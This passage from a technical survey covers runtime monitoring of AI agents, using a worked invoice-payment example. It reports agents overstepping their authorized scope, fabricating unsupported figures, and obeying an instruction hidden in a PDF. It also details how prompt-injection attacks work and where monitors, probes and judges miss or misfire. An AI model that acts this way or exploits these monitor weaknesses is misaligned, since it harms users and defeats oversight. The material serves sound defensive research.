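| 5 | Opens Norwell's bank details | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| 6 | Pays invoice 3107 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 1.38 |

To compute the role score at step 4, the model labels the step mildly unusual, which counts as 0.75. The formula subtracts 0.08 because the step is redundant for making a list and another 0.08 because it widens the job slightly. The role score is therefore 0.59, a deviation of 0.41. Step 5 gets the same labels. Neither step is alarming alone, but together they raise s to 0.66, just over the limit, one step before the payment. A limit on u alone would have been crossed only at step 6, the payment itself. Because the monitor scores a step after its result comes back, Norwell would already have the money.

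This early alarm depends on the label for step 5. If the model had labeled that step as supporting the task instead of redundant, s would have stopped at 0.63 and the alarm would have come after the payment. The alarm at step 5 could also be false, since a clerk who wanted to know whether the goods had arrived might consider step 4 good work.

### Results on 248 runs

For the main test, He and colleagues took 80 tasks from three benchmarks: OSWorld (operating a desktop computer), FinanceBench (answering questions from company filings) and EICU-AC (querying intensive care records). Claude Opus 4.6 produced 248 runs, averaging about eight steps each.

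In 80 benign runs, the agent does the task and stops. Another 81 start exactly like benign runs, but then the researchers tell the agent to depart from the task in a particular way, such as pursuing a hidden side task. In the remaining 87, the agent only appears to make proper progress, which He and colleagues call pseudo-consistency. It may leave a requirement unmet, rely on weak evidence or keep working after finishing the task.

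The monitor was tested with three different models filling in its forms: GPT-4o, Qwen3.5-9B and the much smaller Gemma-4-E4B-it. With the two larger models, F1 on drifting runs was above 93% on every benchmark, and benign coverage, the share of benign runs that finish without an alarm, was at least 95.8%. Each of the two caught 78 of the 81 drifting runs. In the 80 benign runs, GPT-4o raised no false alarms and Qwen raised two. Gemma also raised none, but it was worse at detecting drift in the clinical runs. With Qwen, the mean detection delay was 0.83 steps on OSWorld and close to zero on the other two benchmarks.

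He et al. tested whether the monitor responds to the request by pairing each benign run, unchanged, with the description of a different task from the same benchmark. The monitor's scores separated the mismatched pairs from the originals with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.999, which suggests that it does. The monitor alone uses roughly 32,000 to 37,000 tokens per run.

They also ran four existing systems on the same data, one of them in two versions. These are averages over all benchmarks and models.

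| System | What it judges | Drift F1 | Pseudo-consistency F1 | Benign coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentSpec | Each action, with three fixed rules | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.1% |
| R-Judge | The current step | 28.6% | 1.2% | 99.1% |
| R-Judge | The last three steps | 32.3% | 0.0% | 99.6% |
| AgentAuditor | The whole finished record | 29.5% | 0.7% | 99.6% |
| MAS-Shield | Each step, with rules derived from the task | 66.0% | 67.9% | 3.4% |
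| RGE | The prefix, after every step | 86.2% | 34.3% | 99.1% |

Giving a judge more of the record hardly helped, but R-Judge and AgentAuditor had to answer whether the agent's behavior was safe. A model could reasonably call it safe to pay a real debt, even if nobody had authorized the payment. AgentSpec's three rules covered file deletion, uploads and access to system files, which few of these runs involved. MAS-Shield flagged almost everything, and flagging every run would give a drift F1 of about 67%. The test therefore doesn't show how well an ordinary judge would do if it saw the whole prefix and was asked instead whether the agent was still on the task the user authorized.

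### When nothing shows that the task is finished

On the pseudo-consistent runs, the monitor's median F1 was 18.2% across the nine combinations of benchmark and model. F1 ranged from 0% to 98.4%, depending mostly on the benchmark. GPT-4o detected 30 of 31 such runs on OSWorld but only 1 of 26 on FinanceBench and 1 of 30 on EICU-AC.

On a desktop, the agent's work usually changes something visible. In one OSWorld run, the agent had to turn the volume up to the maximum. It did so at step 4, so any further steps were clearly unnecessary, but it went on "confirming" the result. Steps 5 and 6 scored 0.47 and 0.38. Neither score was high enough to trigger an alarm alone, but the accumulated score reached 0.78 and the monitor raised one.

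In a FinanceBench run, the agent had its answer at step 5 and then made two more cross-checks. A careful analyst might make the same checks, and nothing in the environment changes when an analyst has read enough. The accumulated score peaked at 0.636, just under the limit of 0.65.

He and colleagues conclude that no monitor can reliably tell such runs apart using only the request and the prefix, and that changing the threshold cannot make up for the missing evidence. In their own test with Qwen, though, lowering all the limits by 40% raised F1 on the clinical runs from 18.2% to 42.1%, which corresponds to catching 8 of 30 runs instead of 3, still with no false alarms in the 30 benign runs. The default threshold was therefore responsible for some of the misses, but 22 runs still went undetected at the lower limits.

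The operator can sometimes make it clear when a task is finished. A payment already produces a confirmation from the bank, but a request to "see whether any of these invoices look odd" has no similar signal. The furniture company could add one by requiring the agent to submit its finished list through a dedicated tool. The trust system could then treat any later step as beyond the task unless the clerk asks for more.

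### Rules, step judges and whole-record judges

Fixed rules work well where the operator can write down the procedure. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated a customer support desk where the agent must check eligibility before refunding money, and inserted one fault at a time into correct runs. Eight rules caught every fault of four types, including skipped eligibility checks, and flagged none of 100 clean runs. They caught no faults of the other two types, in which the agent reread the order instead of reading the refund policy or added an invented promise to its reply. Another rule, which required the standard sequence of steps, caught all 50 faults in which the agent reread the order. It also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the original rules had passed.

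Rules that match suspicious text do worse. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested 847 such rules on generated runs of coding agents. The rules flagged 86% of the bad runs, but more than three quarters of the alerts came on harmless steps before the agent had done anything wrong, which a count of flagged runs would not show.

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) proposes a more flexible set of fixed checks. Before the agent takes each action, the software adds the action to a graph of the run and uses deterministic algorithms to look for patterns of drift. The same run therefore always gets the same verdict, which is not guaranteed with a language model. However, a pattern of actions alone does not show what the user authorized. The drifting invoice run, for example, contains an ordinary payment.

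A language model can compare an agent's actions with the user's request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge that does this in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Before the agent takes a potentially harmful action, the judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and decides whether the user authorized that action. It does not receive the agent's own explanations, which might persuade it to approve, or the results of tool calls, which could contain injected text. In Anthropic's tests, adding both made the judge worse at catching overreach. The judge missed the fewest cases when the user's messages were removed, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

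The judge blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the judge treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites existing history. At the furniture company, the judge could make the same mistake with "Deal with the overdue invoices".

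Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the judge with people. In the study, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the judge blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also became less careful as the session went on, but the judge's block rate stayed flat.

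Overreach is harder to spot than obvious danger, however, and tests outside the company had less favorable results. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites tests with a miss rate as high as 81%. In those tests, 36.8% of actions fell outside the judge's scope, perhaps partly because auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without consulting the judge.

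A judge detects faults better when it reads the whole record, and better still when its instructions tell it to check each step. Mohammadi tested the model Qwen2.5 14B on four types of fault that left the agent's final reply unchanged. When the model saw only the customer's request and the reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults of each type, but it flagged the matching clean runs just as often, so it had not detected the faults. When it saw every step and was told to check each one, it caught all of these faults and flagged none of 100 clean runs. When it saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, its flag rate was 69 percentage points higher on faulty runs than on the matching clean runs, compared with 100 points when it was told to check each step.

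The better instruction did not work for every model or fault. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model flagged all 100 clean runs. While checking the steps, the Qwen model caught one of the four wordings of the invented promises every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts.

An agent seems somewhat harder to judge while it is still working. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) compared models that judged a reasoning trace step by step, without seeing later steps, with models that judged the complete trace. Mean balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of clean traces passed, was 0.614 step by step and 0.637 for complete traces. The two conditions also differed in how they divided the trace and how many decisions they required, so missing context may not explain the gap. When judging step by step, DeepSeek-v4-flash flagged about 82% of clean traces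 at least once.

*PASTABench* (2026) points out that complete records of an agent's actions arrive too late to prevent harm, while guards that judge each decision separately miss risks that build up. Late review still has uses. IT Brief Australia describes an OpenAI monitor that checked tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many from deliberate tests. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported.

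A sensible setup for the invoice agent would apply fixed rules at every step, have a judge read the clerk's request and the prefix before every payment, and review complete records overnight. Payments are hard to undo, which justifies a slower check, and the agent makes few of them, so the check adds little delay overall.

### Constructed drift and small samples

He and colleagues' drifting runs probably make detection look easier than it is. The agent followed a directive inserted at a chosen step rather than drifting by itself. In one run, it is changing a browser's privacy settings when an unrelated browser command appears alongside the expected action. All three scores drop sharply at that step, and u jumps from 0.00 to 0.93. Such an abrupt change is easier to detect than a task that grows a little at every step. He and colleagues also defined their five kinds of drift in terms of role,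 goal and evidence, the same three things the monitor measures.

Agents sometimes overstep their task without being told to. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents harmless requests in about 7,500 runs and recorded actions outside the authorized scope. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model and the tool. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%.

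On one set of paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt listed what it was allowed to do, but it overstepped in 17.1% of runs without that list. A detector's test set should therefore include requests as vague as those real users write. It should also include runs that succeed, since *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that coding agents often change more than the user asked and that such violations are "pervasive yet silent".

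The labels for when drift begins are also uncertain. When He and colleagues had another model mark the onset in a sample of their drifting runs, it chose the same step as the original label in 63.2% of cases and came within one step in 84.2%. A reported delay of less than one step is smaller than some of these disagreements.

The percentages are also uncertain because the samples are small. On OSWorld with Qwen, removing the evidence score lowered drift F1 from 95.8% to 91.7%, a difference of one missed run and one false alarm. There were no false alarms in 80 benign runs, but the true rate could still be up to about 4.5% per run. Mohammadi calculates that with no false alarms in 100 clean runs, the true rate could be as high as 3.6%, and if 5% of runs were faulty, precision could be anywhere from 55% to 100%. Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly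 be between about 8% and 30%.

Even a perfect judge of task fit could allow the injected invoice run's payment, because the payment matches the clerk's request. A judge that receives only the clerk's messages and the agent's tool calls might detect that the agent never opened the delivery record, but it would not have the PDF text that explains why.

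## Detecting an injected instruction before the agent acts on it

To find the instruction hidden in Norwell's PDF, a trust system has to examine what the agent reads and how the model responds to it. If the agent opens the PDF at step 4 and pays at step 5, the system could detect the instruction at four points.

| Point in the run | What the trust system can examine | What it can reveal | Time left before the payment |
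| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The PDF arrives | The text that software extracted from it | The PDF contains something that resembles an instruction | The model has not read the text yet, so the system can still remove it |
| The model reads it | The model's activations just before it starts its reply | The model's internal state resembles its state after earlier injections | The time the model takes to write its reply |
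| The plan changes | The agent's written reasoning | The agent has dropped the delivery check | The rest of the reply |
| The agent proposes the payment | The tool call and the text it depends on | The payment depends on the PDF more than on the clerk's request | None, unless software holds the call |

The first two points can show exposure to the instruction, and the last two can show that the agent has adopted it. Waiting therefore gives better evidence about the hidden state but leaves less time to use it. In this run, the last three points fall within one reply.

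### Classifying the text on arrival

A text classifier can screen the PDF before the model reads it. Developers train a small model on examples of attacks and harmless text, and it scores each new document. The classifier doesn't need access to the agent's model, so it works with any agent, and it is fairly quick. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) measured a delay of 120 milliseconds for one input filter, which caught 60% of attacks and flagged 15% of harmless prompts.

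Classifiers tend to miss attacks that are worded differently from their training examples, and to flag harmless text that reads like an instruction. Invoices contain a lot of this harmless text. For example, "Please pay €4,800 within 14 days" is an instruction to a person. Norwell's hidden sentence differs mainly because it addresses the agent and tells it to skip a check.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared several defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use simulated banking, office, Slack and travel applications and some of the data contain injected instructions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and no defense, attacks posing as an important message from the user succeeded 33% of the time. Prompt Guard, a classifier from Meta, reduced this to 20%. PIGuard, another classifier, reduced it to 1.4%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when there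 was no attack fell from 58% to 35%. A general-purpose language model instructed to delete injected text reduced attack success to 0.5%, and the agent still completed 54% of ordinary tasks, but this method requires an extra model call.

Attackers who adapt to a detector lower its measured performance, so rates measured on fixed sets of attacks are probably optimistic.

### TaskTracker and the comparison of activations

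In June 2024, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues argued in *Get my drift?* that it is too hard to define what counts as an instruction, and proposed measuring how the model reacts to the text instead. Their system, TaskTracker, was the first to use a model's activations to detect that outside content had changed the model's task. They call this "task drift", which covers only changes caused by outside text, not an agent widening its task on its own.

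TaskTracker takes two readings. It first gives the model only the user's request and records the activations at the last token. It then gives the model the request together with the document and records them again. Both times, a standard prompt around the text asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out. The difference between the readings is

Δ = a(request + document) − a(request)

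where a(·) stands for the activations. The subtraction removes much of what is specific to the request. A logistic regression, which adds up the numbers in Δ with learned weights and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1, then separates clean documents from poisoned ones.

In an invented example, a model has only two activations, though real models have thousands in each layer. After the model reads the clerk's request, its activations are (1.0, 0.2). A clean invoice changes them to (1.3, 0.3), so Δ is (0.3, 0.1). Norwell's PDF changes them to (1.3, 1.4) instead, so Δ is (0.3, 1.2). If the trained regression multiplies the second number in Δ by 4 and subtracts 3, the results are −2.6 for the clean invoice and 1.8 for Norwell's PDF, which convert to scores of 0.07 and 0.86.

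Abdelnabi and colleagues built a dataset of more than 500,000 examples. For training, they took paragraphs from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, and planted a harmless second task, such as a trivia question, at the beginning, middle or end. The test set added kinds of text absent from the training data, including coding requests, malicious requests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and longer documents from another dataset, HotPotQA.

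TaskTracker was tested on six models with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters, from the Phi-3, Mistral, Mixtral and Llama 3 families. In the best layer of each model, the AUC was at least 0.99. A further test compared TaskTracker, running on the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3, with two text classifiers. The private test set held about 13,000 examples, including very long documents, several languages and synthetic emails.

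| Detector | AUC on the main test set | AUC on the private test set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TaskTracker | 0.996 | 0.934, or 0.989 after retraining |
| Prompt Shields, a commercial classifier | 0.988 | 0.959 |
| Prompt Guard | 0.974 | 0.728 |

Prompt Shields had an advantage on the private set because its developers had trained it on similar data.

In another of their experiments, the clean paragraphs contained questions as a natural part of the text ("you may be wondering..."), and the poisoned ones contained the same questions as commands to the model. Activations from the smallest model's early layers barely distinguished the two, with AUCs of about 0.6, but those from later layers reached 0.99. The activations therefore carry some information about whether the text is addressed to the model, which distinguishes Norwell's hidden sentence from an ordinary invoice line such as "please pay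 within 14 days".

TaskTracker needs access to the model's activations. It adds little computation: one reading of the request, one of the request with the document, and a simple regression. For a trust system, its main error is that it flags exposure to a planted task even when the model ignores it. The signal was about equally strong whether or not the model carried out the task. The experiments also used a single request followed by a document, while an agent reads many tool results over a long run.

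### Probes on working agents

Later work moved to agents and mostly dropped the subtraction. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes, which are classifiers that read a model's activations directly, on AgentDojo runs by eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. Each probe reads the activations just before the agent starts its reply and estimates whether the latest tool result contains an injection. On applications, attacks and system prompts that were all absent from training, the probe at each model's best layer had an AUC between 0.934 and 0.979.

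In the two models where Dong and colleagues compared positions, the signal was strongest around the start of the reply and weaker after the agent had written its tool call. A probe should therefore run before the reply, which also leaves the most time before the agent acts. They also had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, read the logs of other agents, and a probe on Qwen3-8B did about as well as a probe on each agent itself. An operator that rents a closed model could use this arrangement, but it would have to run a second model alongside the agent.

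The agent's written reasoning was less dependable. Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which the probe had detected an injection. In the two main kinds of failure, the reasoning either never mentioned the risk or mentioned it, but the agent followed the instruction anyway. When the reasoning did contain an effective defense, the attack failed 92.9% of the time. A trust system can therefore treat explicit resistance in the plan as good evidence that the agent is healthy, but it cannot take reassurance from a plan that does not mention the PDF.

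They also tested whether a warning at this point comes early enough. When the probe's score passed 0.5, software inserted a short reminder about injections at the start of the agent's reasoning on that turn and the next three. The success rate of difficult attacks fell from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B. The larger model completed 89.7% of ordinary tasks with this defense, 92.4% with no defense, and 82.4% when the reminder appeared on every turn.

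Other probes are used to detect the hijacked action itself. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) reports that a probe on Qwen3-8B identified 97.4% of failures at a 5% false alarm rate. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a probe reading the activations at the tool call identified 86.9% at the same false alarm rate. If that 5% rate applied independently to each call, most 20-call runs with no failures would raise at least one false alarm.

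### False alarms on ordinary traffic

A high AUC can come from the way researchers built the test. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a probe on an agent that works from screenshots. The probe separated clean screens from screens with a malicious banner with an AUC of 0.998. They then replaced the malicious text with gibberish in the same banner. Across 20 matched screens, they could not show that the probe scored the malicious banners higher than the gibberish ones. The probe may have mostly detected the presence of a banner. Their test used one model and was too small to rule out that the probe also picked up some of the text's meaning.

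Dong and colleagues knew of this result and argued that larger training sets and unfamiliar test settings reduce the problem. However, a test on new data cannot expose a shortcut that works on both the training data and the new data. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) used Dong and colleagues' training method on six open models and found such a shortcut. In AgentDojo, injections arrive at predictable moments and make the tool result longer. A classifier given only seven numbers about position and length, with no data from inside the model, reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.98.

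Kale and Vishwanath therefore built harmless counterparts of each attack. The clean twin is the same moment in the same task without the injection. The look-alike has the attack's formatting around a harmless notice. A third counterpart contains an instruction to a person, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. They also retrained the probes with clean twins and look-alikes as negative examples. These are the median shares flagged at the default threshold of 0.5:

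| What the agent has just read | Familiar applications: standard probe | Familiar applications: retrained probe | New applications: standard probe | New applications: retrained probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

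The third row is the closest to an ordinary invoice, and even the retrained probe wrongly flagged a third of those cases in familiar applications. In new applications, it raised fewer false alarms but missed many more of the plain-text attacks.

The threshold matters as much as the training data. At the default setting in familiar applications, the standard probe sent 31.5% of tool results for a second check, compared with 7.4% for the retrained probe. An invoice agent that reads 200 tool results a day would need about 63 checks with the standard probe and 15 with the retrained one. Kale and Vishwanath also tried a stricter threshold, set so that each probe flagged only 1% of normal tool results in the applications it was trained on. In familiar applications, the retrained probe then caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the standard probe caught 79%. Most of this gain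 came from a better fitting method, since the same classifier caught 91% without the new examples. In new applications the figures were 82% and 80%.

Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic runs injection probes on tool results in many of its products, but their own measurements come from simulated traffic. They assumed that 1% of tool results carry an attack, far above the rate researchers have found on public web pages. Operators can set a probe's threshold from their own normal traffic, without examples of attacks. With thresholds set this way, the standard probe caught 87% of successful attacks on new applications, while the retrained probe caught 74%.

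A plain text filter can also benefit from better training data. Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple word-based classifier on the same examples, and it flagged only 4% of look-alikes in familiar applications. In new applications, it caught 87% of successful attacks when its threshold was set on local traffic, but only 38% when it kept the threshold from training. The retrained probe lost much less when it kept its threshold in a new application, which is a practical reason to prefer a probe when the operator can access activations.

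*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares a probe on Llama 3.1 8B with text-based detectors at equal false alarm rates on harmless data. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, Prompt Guard 2 caught 37% of indirect injections and the probe caught 21%. At 3%, a second text-based detector caught 27% and the probe 60%. At 4.4%, a language model acting as judge caught 7% and the probe 65%. The probe did better only where the operator could tolerate several false alarms per hundred harmless inputs.

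### Tracing a proposed payment to its source

When the agent proposes to pay Norwell, the trust system can check which text prompted the tool call. One source of evidence is attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the token the model is writing. *What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AttnLocate, a system that uses these weights to find the instruction behind a tool call.

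AttnLocate averages the weights within each layer and then across layers, giving the most influence to layers about two thirds of the way through the model. It keeps only the weights that link the tool call to outside content. For the Norwell payment, this should produce a curve along the PDF's text that peaks at the hidden sentence. A small neural network marks where the peak begins and ends, or outputs that there is none. Software then looks up who supplied that passage and whether the source has the authority to order the action. Norwell has no authority to tell the agent to skip a check, so the system would raise an alarm.

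Across ten agent configurations, AttnLocate detected 93.4% of successful attacks with a false alarm rate of 6.7%. The passages it marked overlapped well with the true instructions, with the shared text averaging 74% of the combined text. Detection fell from 97% in contexts of at most 256 tokens to 86% in contexts of more than 2,048, although false alarms fell as well. Invoice runs could easily exceed 2,048 tokens. Gao and colleagues also ran two text scanners, which caught 51% to 67% of attacks and raised false alarms in 37% to 47% of harmless cases. The comparison may be unfair to the scanners, because the test counts only successful attacks as positive and a scanner cannot detect whether the agent will obey.

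AttnLocate needs the model's attention weights, so only providers and operators running open models can use it. It makes no extra model calls, but Gao and colleagues trained a separate detector for each combination of model and dataset. A detector trained on Qwen3-8B still reached AUCs of 0.86 to 0.92 on other models without retraining.

*CausalArmor* (2026) traces a proposed action to its source by removing the user's request and each outside passage, one at a time, and measuring how much support for the action drops. If a passage supports the action more than the user's request does, the system cleans that passage. To limit overhead, it runs this process only before privileged actions such as payments.

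Legitimate payments can fail this test, because an agent often needs outside information to do what the user asked. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, built 24 cases to measure the effect. In one case, a user asks the agent to send money to Alice and either supplies her account number or leaves the agent to look it up with a legitimate tool. The payment is identical and equally authorized in both versions. The researchers reconstructed CausalArmor's score from its published description, and in all 24 cases the score moved toward the attack region when the information came from a tool.

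The harmless change moved the average score about twice as far as a real violation, in which the money went to someone else. With a threshold strict enough to avoid every false alarm, the score detected only 12 of 48 unauthorized actions with Llama as the scoring model and 18 of 48 with Gemma. This is a serious problem for the furniture company because its clerk asks the agent to "pay the day's invoices". Every amount and account number then comes from a document, so a legitimate payment could look much like an injected one.

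*Agent-Sentry* (2026) found a milder form of the same problem. It checks where an action's values came from and uses a language model to judge ambiguous cases. This preserved 97.0% to 99.4% of legitimate use for banking, Slack, travel, workspace and daily life agents, but 91.8% to 93.7% for GitHub and shopping agents, because their ordinary actions often use values from untrusted pages. The invoice agent does banking work, but like the shopping agent, it often needs values from untrusted content.

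### Running the step again

A trust system can also repeat the step under changed conditions and compare the results. This requires only calling the model, so it works with closed models.

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs the agent a second time at each step without the user's request. This second run receives a neutral prompt that normally requires no tools, along with everything the tools have returned so far. If the real agent proposes a call that closely resembles one from the second run, MELON raises an alarm, since the call evidently did not depend on the user's request. MELON stores earlier calls from the second run because the real agent may finish the user's task before it starts the attacker's.

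If the invoice contains Norwell's hidden sentence, MELON's second run would read it and might well propose the payment, which would match the real call. With an ordinary invoice, the second run should produce no call. But if the model treats "please pay €4,800 to this account" as an instruction to itself, the healthy payment will match too and MELON will raise a false alarm. MELON misses an attack when the second run fails to reproduce the attacker's call. In He, Zhu and colleagues' comparison, attacks against MELON succeeded 0.3% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 10.5% on Llama 3.3 70B.

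He, Zhu and colleagues built AttriGuard, which keeps the user's request but weakens the outside content. A language model rewrites each tool result to keep the facts but remove the force of any commands. For example, "Skip the delivery check and pay" might become "The text states that the delivery check should be skipped and the invoice paid." The same agent, with the same history of actions, then chooses its next step again. If it proposes an identical call, AttriGuard allows the original call. If it proposes the same tool with different details, a language model checks whether the original call fits the user's task. If it doesn't use that tool, AttriGuard blocks the original call. On the injected run, the agent would probably open the delivery record instead of paying when it chooses again. On the healthy run, it has already read that record, so it should propose the payment both times.

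AttriGuard stopped every fixed attack in He, Zhu and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, but used about twice as many tokens as an undefended agent. Agents completed nearly as many tasks with it as without it, except when Llama 3.3 70B handled travel bookings, where the completion rate fell by about 20%. Those tasks can take 18 tool calls, and the model's choices varied between runs even without an attack, so AttriGuard sometimes blocked legitimate calls.

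Ahad and colleagues got less favorable results on their matched cases. AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorized actions and 36.3% of unauthorized ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Unauthorized calls more often matched the repeated step exactly and so skipped the judge. In complete runs on 14 tasks with conflicting text in the tool results, AttriGuard did reduce the unauthorized outcome from 17 of 70 runs to 2. The agent usually recovered after AttriGuard blocked an unauthorized call, but the user did not get the intended result in any of the nine cases where AttriGuard blocked an authorized call.

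Weakening commands also leaves false facts unchanged. If Norwell's PDF contained only a wrong account number and no instruction, the agent would probably propose the same payment both times, and AttriGuard would allow it.

### Canary credentials and gradual leaks

Some injections try to steal the agent's credentials. To detect these, an operator can plant a fake key, called a canary credential or honeytoken, in the text the agent can see. No legitimate task uses the key, so if it appears in the agent's output, something has gone wrong. The operator must be able to control the agent's context and scan its output, but doesn't need access to the model's internals.

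Chauhan and Revankar combined canaries with two other monitors. If the agent's context contains m real credentials and k canaries, and an attacker picks one at random, the chance of detection is

P(detection) = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

where β is the chance that the scanner misses a canary that leaks. With one real bank token, four canaries and β = 1%, detection would be 0.8 × 0.99, or about 79%. The formula assumes that the attacker cannot tell real credentials from fake ones. Chauhan and Revankar generate canaries that statistically resemble real keys, and they keep the real credentials in a separate store that the tools read directly.

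The first monitor runs before the agent writes anything. It measures how far the activations at the end of the prompt are from their usual values on harmless prompts, and a small neural network turns these distances into an alarm. The second scans the finished text for canaries. The third adds up leakage over a conversation, because an attacker could extract a key one character at a time without any single reply looking suspicious.

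| Monitor, tested on single prompts | Attacks detected | Harmless prompts flagged | Added delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canary scan alone | 30% | 0% | 2 ms |
| Activation monitor alone | 88% | 1.5% | 1 ms |
| All monitors without activations | 71% | 0.8% | 14 ms |
| All monitors | 94% | 1.8% | 16 ms |

The canary scan almost never raises a false alarm, but it misses any theft that does not expose a canary in recognizable form. Combining the monitors catches more attacks but also accumulates their false alarms, since any one of them can raise an alarm.

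To test detection of gradual leaks, Chauhan and Revankar wrote 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns each. The third monitor estimates how many bits of information about the secret each reply reveals, and blocks the conversation when the total reaches 10. It detected 90% of the leaks, on average at turn 9, and blocked no harmless conversations. LlamaGuard, a safety classifier that judged each turn separately, detected 12%. The monitor's estimate cannot exceed about 4.1 bits per turn, so the total takes at least three turns to reach the limit. The monitor missed some short conversations in which the leak came early. Chauhan and Revankar call the results preliminary and describe the score as a practical signal that is not guaranteed to capture all leakage.

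Their prototype examines ordinary text output and ignores the arguments of tool calls, where agents often use credentials. It would miss a stolen key that the agent put into an API request. Nothing in the Norwell payment would trigger it either, because the agent uses the company's real token for its normal purpose and reveals no secret.

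## Checking whether the agent's information is sound

Suppose Norwell's next invoice contains a false account number but no hidden instruction. The clerk has asked the agent to pay the day's invoices, the timber has arrived, and the order and delivery record match the invoice. But a thief has broken into Norwell's mailbox and put their own bank details in the PDF, so the agent pays the thief €4,800.

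The agent is still doing its task, so comparing the run with the clerk's request shows no deviation, and there is no injected instruction for a detector to find. Paying is also the sensible next step for an agent that believes the PDF. The agent may be highly confident because all its documents agree.

Agents often fail to catch such errors themselves. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered the results that three kinds of tool returned to 14 models. When a web search gave a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one, the agents repeated it 68.0% of the time. They repeated false claims from another model's summary 40.1% of the time and wrong results from a code tool 35.5% of the time. When a model had answered a question correctly without tools, the false search result still replaced the right answer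 56.4% of the time. In a smaller test, four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, adopted about half of the false search results.

Some agents questioned the false result in their reasoning, or wrote down the correct value, and then gave the user the false one without a warning. They also tended to make more tool calls when a result was wrong, especially with the code tool. A trust system can use both signs, though neither appears reliably.

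Agents notice explicit errors much more easily than plausible wrong values. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) inserted single faults into runs of 24 multi-step tasks with six models. The agents treated a result as a problem in 91.3% of runs when the tool returned an error message, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where nothing was wrong, so the 58.8% probably includes many remarks unrelated to the fault.

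### Five kinds of poor information

| Kind | Example in an invoice run | Most suitable check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing | The agent has no delivery record. | Test whether the material suffices for the decision. |
| Stale | The agent's copy of the ledger is two days old. | Check the record's source and age, and reload it. |
| Contradictory | The order lists 40 boards and the delivery record lists 30. | Compare the sources and hold the payment until someone resolves the conflict. |
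| Invented | The ledger lookup fails, but the agent states a balance anyway. | Trace the figure to a tool result. |
| Planted | The PDF contains a thief's account number. | Consult an independent reference. |

Two other checks are not specific to any one of the five kinds. Checking the format of a result can catch damaged data before the agent fills the gap by making something up. Measuring the model's uncertainty could in principle help with all five, but results have been mixed.

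### Tracing figures and validating form

In a grounding check, software searches the run's tool results for the numbers and names in the agent's answer or proposed action. If the agent reports that the company owes Norwell €4,800, that amount should appear in the ledger or the invoice, or be calculable from amounts that do.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four agents in 2,100 runs with faulty tools. The agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3% of all runs, and in 38.3% of the runs where a tool returned incomplete data. One agent received half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750.

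Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor. Its code rejects an answer if none of the answer's main values appears in any tool result, and recalculates totals from the rows the agent retrieved. A language model handles the remaining cases and supervises the agent's steps after an error. With the monitor, fabricated answers fell to 10.8% and correct ones rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, although this does not show how much the grounding check contributed. An earlier version only asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

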